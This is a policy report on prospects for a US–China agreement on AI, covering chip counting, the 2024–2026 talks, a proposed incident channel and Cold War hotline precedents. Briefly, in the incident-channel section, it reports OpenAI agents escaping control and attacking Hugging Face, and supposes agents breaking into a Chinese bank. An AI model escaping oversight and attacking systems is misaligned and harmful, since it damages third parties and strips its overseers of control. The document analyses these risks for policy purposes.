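# Prospects for a US–China agreement on AI, and the economic dependence that might motivate one

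## What an agreement on AI could contain

The United States and China develop most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2024 their governments have held talks about the dangers of these models and made a few joint promises. Specialists who follow the talks disagree about how much further they could go. Some would settle for a regular exchange of technical advice, and others hope for limits on what either country may build. Much depends on what the two governments would be trying to control and on the legal form of their promises. (In its documents of 2026 the Trump administration often calls AI "super intelligence", by which it means AI in general and not machines that surpass people.)

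### Compute and the counting of chips

A company that wants to build a frontier model needs engineers, data, electricity and compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A model acquires its abilities during training, when computers use a huge stock of examples to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took a number of operations equal to about 5 followed by 26 zeros, though it labels the figure speculative.

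Chips are the easiest AI input for a government to count. Ideas and data can be copied with little trace, but an advanced AI chip is a specialised object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and very few companies can make one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres, and that chips designed by one American company, Nvidia, provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Outsiders can also use chip companies' earnings reports and other disclosures to estimate how many chips of each type exist, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains. Stanford HAI gives the world total as 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

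Smuggling makes chip counts unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were shipped to China illegally through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Trade records sometimes reveal smuggling afterwards. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

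The number of chips used to train a model is also an imprecise guide to its ability. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out four months after Grok 4 and scored within three points of it on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Governments that agreed on a compute limit would probably have to lower it as methods improved.

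### Three things that "control" can mean

When officials talk about controlling AI, they may mean keeping people in command of weapons, limiting the development of dangerous models, or keeping capable models away from criminals and terrorists. A government can support one of these and reject the others.

An agreement could forbid both militaries from letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both affirmed that people should keep control of that decision, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in their Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The rule would require little change from a government that already intends to follow it, and it would not restrict what companies build.

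An agreement could limit how companies develop AI, for example by capping the compute that a laboratory may spend on research, an idea that Parrack (2026) examines in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. Such a cap responds to the worry that AI systems will help build more capable successors, and that progress will outrun people's ability to keep control. Parrack treats the cap as an American decision, but two governments could adopt one together, and several draft treaties would limit the compute of individual training runs. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the current talks to aim at agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report his view, think this asks too much because it would turn an exchange of information into an arms control negotiation before the two sides had restored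 a minimum of trust.

A rule aimed at criminals and terrorists would govern access to AI models. It might require developers to guard the weights of their most capable models and vet the people who use them. After President Donald Trump met Xi in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a planned protocol was meant to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The US government imposed a similar rule on one family of models in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods and technologies abroad or require a license for it. By July, MacCarthy and Schonander report, it had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to American users it had approved.

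China would find an access rule harder to accept, because its companies publish the weights of almost all their models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and no later agreement can recall the copies. This already poses a practical danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. MacCarthy and Schonander still advise Washington not to press China on this, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to use safety as a pretext for holding back Chinese competitors.

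### From dialogue to treaty

The weakest arrangement is dialogue, in which officials meet and exchange information but make no commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the two governments go no further than this for now. Technical experts would compare how they test models and how they reduce the risks they find, and neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. Neither country's legislature has to approve such meetings, but Congress can refuse to fund them. In 2011 it barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China.

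Notification goes a step further, since each side agrees to warn the other of certain events. The two defence ministries signed a memorandum in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities, and in September 2026 the governments agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Ministries can make an arrangement like this without a vote in either country's legislature, unless they choose to make it legally binding.

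A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is an example. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement rather than the policy, which each leader had his own reasons to support. An American president can make a political commitment alone, and a successor can drop it without breaking any law. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of some important non-binding documents, but Congress does not vote on them. China's leadership can authorise a political commitment without submitting it to the legislature.

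An executive agreement is binding under international law but does not need the Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. The president can base it on an existing treaty, an act of Congress or his own constitutional powers. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars a president from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or further legislation. It is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model could count as an armament under the act. Chinese law has no exact counterpart to the executive agreement. Under a 1990 law, negotiators may sign in the name of the state, the government or a single ministry, and the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many agreements that do not need ratification.

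A treaty in the American sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it, which almost always requires votes from both parties. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister, ratifies extradition treaty* (2026) describes an ordinary case, in which the committee voted on 28 August 2026 to ratify an extradition treaty with Hungary at a closing session where it also adopted a healthcare law and approved a new minister. The Communist Party's leaders settle such matters before the vote, so an agreement Xi signs is much more likely to be ratified than one an American president signs.

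Even after ratifying an agreement to limit AI training, the United States would need a law that let the government enforce the limit on the private companies that build its frontier models. The export controls that Washington applied to Fable and Mythos regulate foreign access and do not cap how much compute a company may use at home.

### What "binding" means without a court

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only when both have consented, and neither country accepts its jurisdiction in general. Each can also veto sanctions in the United Nations Security Council.

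The legal form of an agreement still matters. If one party to a treaty commits a serious breach, the other has legal grounds to suspend or end its own obligations. Treaties often require a state to give notice before it leaves, and a legislature that has passed laws to carry out a treaty would have to repeal them. But states can still leave, as the United States did in 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. States keep their word mostly because they expect that if they cheat, the other side will stop complying too.

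That expectation means little if cheating stays hidden, so much of the debate about AI agreements concerns verification, the methods by which one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Some promises need less verification than others. Biden and Xi each thought it wise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons whatever the other did, so neither needed inspectors before saying so. A cap on training would need more verification, because a country that kept to the cap while its rival secretly exceeded it would fall behind. A government would therefore want to see inspections or chip records before it signed.

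### Why these two countries

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of frontier AI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up Epoch AI's estimates and finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Ownership is more unequal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than 70 per cent at the end of 2025, including about a quarter for Google alone, and the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies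 rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would raise it to roughly 8 per cent. Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one.

The gap in model quality is much smaller, and it varies with the measure. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The most recent figure, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is smaller. It measures how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable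 5.2, the best public model. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

That lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The figure also excludes Chinese models with closed weights. Still, it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

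Other comparisons put the two countries closer. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted in October that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi above the flagship models of OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Stanford's annual survey counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and found a 2.7 per cent difference in performance between the best on each side, according to Caixin Global's summary, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Wang, by contrast, thinks that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Three to nine months is a fair range for models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have better models that they have not released, so the true gap could be different.

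A lead this short makes each government watch what the other would get out of a deal. Scholars of international relations call what a state gains compared with its rival its relative gains. A cap on research might make both countries safer and still fail because one of them expected to gain less than the other. American critics of a cap fear losing their lead of a few months. Parrack answers that chips matter more than those months. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so the United States could slow down and still keep pace. The same calculation could put Beijing off, since a cap on research alone would leave the Americans with nine times as much compute for using AI in the economy and the armed forces.

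Economic interdependence might give the US and China a reason to avoid a rupture, over AI or anything else, because cutting trade or investment would hurt both. If one side would lose more, or lose sooner, the dependence is asymmetric, and the less exposed government can threaten to cut trade or investment. American leverage is most obvious in chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's strongest leverage is its control over rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

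## What the two governments agreed on AI from 2024 to 2026

Neither government has so far used that leverage to get an agreement that limits the other's AI. Between May 2024 and November 2026, their officials held two confirmed rounds of talks on AI, and their leaders discussed it at several summits. The resulting promises are short, and none is legally binding.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Officials first used it in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

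The delegations compared their approaches to AI risk for a day and did not issue a joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China's Foreign Ministry said its officials had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

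The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where they backed each other's non-binding General Assembly resolutions on AI. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and had made a vaguer statement about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

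The nuclear promise made in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision. A government could still use AI to analyze early-warning data, assess whether an attack had begun and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. American policy was already stricter, because the Pentagon had committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima promise therefore required no change in US policy. For Beijing, it was apparently the first public commitment of this kind. It remains the only specific promise about how the two countries will use AI that both governments have published in matching words.

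### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Official talks on AI lapsed when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Xi named AI as one of several possible fields for cooperation when the two leaders met in South Korea that October, but they made no commitment on it until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May, in answer to a question at a daily briefing, that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, agenda or level for the talks. Bessent had talked about keeping models from non-state actors, while Guo spoke more broadly of promoting AI development and improving its governance.

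The dialogue took four months to arrange. On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, it was for economic consultations that covered tariffs as well as AI. Apart from its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in only one sentence. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

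Bessent told CNBC more about the content. According to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he hoped to begin discussing protocols so that the two sides could agree on what the main risks were. He mentioned non-state actors, particularly in cyberspace, and AI agents that escape control. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running programs.)

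Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording, and the Chinese wording is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Two days later the Commerce Ministry added some details, reported in Li's *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026).

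| | White House, 25 September | Foreign Ministry, 26 September | Commerce Ministry, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super Intelligence (SI) | AI | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | He and Bessent lead it, under the trade consultations, and have held the first session |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
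| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Before the end of November |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to set one up |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but China's statement the next day used "AI" throughout. The new name came from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and signed an executive order on 29 September to replace it (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). The difference does little harm while the two sides are only talking, but it could cause trouble in a binding agreement. If a treaty required each country to report "SI incidents", one government could take the term in its usual, stronger sense and argue that no such incident had ever happened.

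The dialogue and the incident channel are political commitments, not legal ones. Washington and Beijing issued separate lists of their promises in September 2026, and nothing in the wording on AI suggests that either wanted to create a legal duty. Neither government has published a signed joint text, though the lack of a signature is not decisive, because whether an agreement is binding in international law depends mainly on whether the parties meant to bind themselves. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they recorded what the two states had undertaken to do, but in that case both foreign ministers had signed the same document.

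Unlike the leaders' statements, the Commerce Ministry's account assigns AI to the officials who negotiate tariffs. The two sides had sent diplomats and security staff to Geneva. He Lifeng and Bessent are more senior, talk often, and can take a problem directly to their leaders. But neither of them oversees the testing of AI models or commands armed forces, and a trade dispute could interrupt their talks on AI. The two militaries are working on their own communication channel. China's Foreign Ministry added to its list that they would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

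### Shenzhen and the November round

In remarks for a New York audience on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September statements had not mentioned such testing. At the September summit, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

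Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, quotes him wording the rule in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

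These versions would have different effects. Suppose a commander approves an offensive and then lets a swarm of drones choose its own targets. The commander would comply with a ban on launching major operations without human involvement, but would break a rule requiring human involvement in every military decision. The Pentagon would struggle to accept the stricter rule. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it permits some weapons that select targets on their own once a person has activated them.

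China's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article uses the words "the two sides agreed" about an action plan for the wider relationship but not about AI, and its summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI.

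Such summaries are selective, and Xi may have said more than Xinhua reported. But Beijing published the nuclear promise in 2024, which makes the omission in 2026 harder to dismiss. For now, the only source for the military pledge is Bessent's description of a conversation. If his description is accurate, the pledge covers far more than the Lima promise, since it would apply to conventional war. But the evidence for it is weaker, because nobody can compare the two governments' wording.

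The phrase "minimum guardrails", which some accounts use for what the two sides have agreed or are about to agree, does not appear in either government's September wording on AI, in Xinhua's report from Shenzhen or in the remarks Reuters quoted from Bessent's interview. It also does not fit well with what Trump said about guardrails in September. Without a first-hand source, the phrase is better read as commentary than as a term of any agreement.

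It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as promised. Bessent, Greer and He held a video call on 6 November. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, but does not mention AI. Ten days after the call, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary of 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as scheduled for November, although the Shenzhen summit had ended five days earlier.

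As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI. Bessent was in the city for the summit, so he may have held an unpublicised session there with He. Or Washington may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. There is no public list of attendees and no public account of what they discussed about testing models. The New York session is the only one in Trump's second term that both governments have confirmed.

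### What would follow an alert

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete promise, but they have not said how it would work. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what notice each side would give. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had still not explained in public who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. There is also no public sign that the channel has begun to operate.

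In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When CNBC asked Bessent about such incidents in September, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible, not "a group of agents".

If the next such agents broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers and mistake it for a US military operation. A prompt warning from Washington could correct them, but American officials would first have to learn of the incident from the company, which might need days to understand what its agents had done. California's law on frontier AI gives developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. An international channel will be slow if the government sending the warning has to wait that long to learn of the incident.

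Washington would then have to decide how much to reveal. A useful warning would describe how the agents got in, and China might use that information to get into American banks. Officials in Beijing would also have to believe the warning. They might doubt even an honest one, because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the same channel to blame a runaway model.

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends reserving the channel for dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. Officials would use other channels for hostile acts that one government attributes to the other. This is sensible, because the two governments would otherwise soon use the channel to trade accusations. But a warning would help most in the first hours of an incident, when nobody may know whether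 it was an accident or an attack. The channel would therefore have to accept reports of events whose cause is still unknown.

Logogram would also make every report voluntary. In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon it was also had to make every effort to render it harmless. A similar agreement on AI might require a warning whenever a developer could not shut down an agent running on computers in the other country.

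A voluntary line is easier to agree on, which may be reason enough to choose one for a first arrangement. But if Washington sends no warning, Beijing cannot tell whether nothing has happened or American officials have decided to keep quiet.

### Earlier hotlines and incident agreements

Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up the link in June 1963, and it began operating on 30 August. An annex specified the cable route, the machines at each end and the encryption method. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it had no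 duty to reply. Operators tested the line every hour.

The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, on 8 June, the US Navy launched aircraft towards it, and Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin why. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. The hotline worked because both sides feared a nuclear war and because trained people were already at the machines. It did not require the two sides to trust each other or settle anything in advance.

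The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. Soviet and American warships had been harassing each other for years. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan within two days, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying close to an American aircraft carrier. The two navies agreed on rules that a captain could apply on the bridge. For example, he was not to aim guns or missile launchers at a passing ship in a simulated attack, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Ships would signal their intentions, and each navy would report incidents through the other's naval attaché instead of protesting publicly.

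Naval officers also met every year to review the complaints. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Serious incidents became less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union regarded as its own. The agreement applied only to the high seas and could not settle a dispute about where American ships were allowed to sail.

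American and Chinese officials have had much less success. By 1998 they had a telephone line between their presidents and an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but the agreement set no detailed rules of conduct and did not require them to communicate in an emergency. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours they did not take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a carefully worded letter of regret.

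The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had already cancelled several other military exchanges in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

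The equipment was not the problem in either case. Chinese officers generally cannot speak for their government until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, so in a fast crisis they may have nothing they are allowed to say. Beijing has also cut off military contact in response to US actions it objected to, and a hotline is of little use to a government that expects the other side to stop answering in a crisis.

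Chinese officers do sometimes take American calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Milley told Li that the United States was not planning one. He called again in January 2021. The two men had spoken before, no one had died, and China gave up nothing by listening. An early warning about a misbehaving AI agent might resemble this call more than the one Austin tried to make after the balloon incident.

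A closer precedent in technology is the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to set up lines for serious cyber incidents, one of them through centres that already exchanged notices about nuclear weapons. The Obama administration used such a line on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived, but Russia went on denying the operation. A reliable line does not resolve a dispute when one government believes that the other acted on purpose.

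The naval agreement is probably a better model for AI than the presidential hotline. Most AI incidents will be too small or too technical for a head of government, at least at first, and the people who can judge them work in security agencies and companies. If those specialists exchanged routine reports, they would learn what a normal report from the other side looks like. The September promise allows for this, but the trade officials who lead the dialogue would have to delegate the work.

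### Empty gestures or useful habits

Sceptics have good grounds for saying the talks have achieved little. A news report on the September summit, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), described Xi's visit as more pomp than substance. No American or Chinese company has had to change how it trains or releases a model because of these talks. The nuclear promise matched what the United States was already doing, and the military pledge has no agreed text. The governments may also like dialogue because it lets them look responsible without giving anything up. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions that China most resents, and neither leader cancelled the meeting. One could take this as proof that the relationship is now sturdy, or that the AI talks are too unimportant for anyone to use as a threat.

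Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but says another limit is that governments use an incident channel only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare tests would move toward such requirements, but it would not oblige anyone to pass the tests.

Those who defend small steps mostly concede that the results are modest. Wang Yong of Peking University, whom Li quotes, described the September results as "staged, partial". Defenders argue that repeated contact could lead to more. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, argues in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that work between officials and militaries could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. MacCarthy and Schonander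 similarly suggest that the expert exchanges they recommend on AI might eventually cover red lines and limits on releasing models.

The Cold War offers some support for this view. The hotline memorandum preceded a partial ban on nuclear tests by less than two months, and the naval agreement led to a wider agreement in 1989 on dangerous military activities. But the American and Soviet governments' growing fear of war may have caused the early agreements as well as the later ones, so the timing doesn't show that the hotline led to the test ban.

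The US–China record is less encouraging than the US–Soviet one. The American and Chinese militaries began regular maritime talks in 1998 and adopted rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The talks did not lead China to show restraint, because it objected to the American flights themselves and did not want to make them safer. Soviet and American captains, by contrast, both wanted to avoid collisions, and each could do the other the same damage.

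The two governments may have more shared interests in AI than in aerial surveillance. Neither wants a criminal group to steal a model that can attack banks, and each has companies whose AI agents could cause an accident in the other's territory. These interests are enough to support a warning line between the governments, but not a limit on training.

Habits also need repetition, and the two governments have held only two confirmed rounds of AI talks, in Geneva and New York. The rounds were 28 months apart and involved different officials and, on the American side, a different administration. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. They could use the meeting to name an office at each end of the channel and set a date for a test message. This would make someone in each government responsible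 for answering, without constraining either country's AI industry.

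## What Washington and Beijing want

Any agreement more demanding than a warning line depends on what Trump and Xi want from AI, and on what legislators, companies and security officials in each country would accept. People in both capitals disagree about this, though the disagreements are much easier to see in Washington.

### The Trump administration

Trump regards AI as a race that the United States is winning. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, he told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but he ended by saying "we want to have some guardrails" (transcript in Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). By September his position had hardened. He told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly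 talking AI guardrails*). On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", presumably meaning that the Department of Justice can prosecute people who misuse AI.

Trump also wrote in his post that China agreed with him. A few hours later, Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) described this remark as a sign of some openness to boundaries.

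Trump's objection makes more sense against limits on development than against a warning line. Bessent said that same week that Washington had proposed such a line.

Bessent treats the American lead as the reason to talk, because it gives the United States a chance to write the rules while it is strong. Before the May summit, he said Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He called keeping that lead "of utmost importance". He also wanted to apply American best practices and values to AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

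That chance may not last. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If the gap keeps closing, that gives Washington a reason to settle terms soon and Beijing a reason to wait.

### Congress and the fear of concessions

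The debate in Congress is mostly about chips, and many members fear that Trump will trade away export controls for a successful summit. During Xi's visit in September, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks that include technology executives. Representative Jill Tokuda led a letter from House Democrats urging Trump to make no concessions on advanced AI chips, according to Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America's AI advantage* (2026). The White House replied that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

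Republicans have used milder language about the president but want much the same thing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for tighter technology restrictions before the September summit, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). In a November interview, excerpted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), he said Congress should write the administration's chip limits into law so they would outlast it. He did not object to the leaders meeting and thought it important that they discuss nuclear risks, but he did not expect any agreements.

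Two bills in Congress would tighten export controls. One, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to report any that were diverted. A House committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to none in March. The other, from the Republican Pete Ricketts with Schumer among its sponsors, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Republican leaders agreed to attach both to the annual defence bill, but in September that bill was stalled until after the elections. In November, Bessent said of the curbs on AI chips, "We just need them enforced", according to the headline of *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

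Such laws would prevent a president from relaxing the controls on his own, which would take away the concession Beijing is most likely to ask for. The Cotton bill could also help inspectors verify a US–China agreement to limit compute, since they would need to know where the chips were, though its sponsors do not seem to intend this.

Several analysts expect China to use any talks on AI to get the controls lifted. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, bases this on the 2024 Geneva meeting. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls removed. Geopolitechs adds that China's science, industry and internet agencies also took part, though in supporting roles. Singer wants Washington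 to reject any trade of "chips for safety" but favours talks on how to test models for the most extreme risks.

More recent evidence supports Singer's expectation. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. The Fudan University researchers describe chips as the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. American negotiators should therefore expect the subject to come up. But they can refuse, as they did in 2024, and Beijing could also be interested in safety even though it wants chips.

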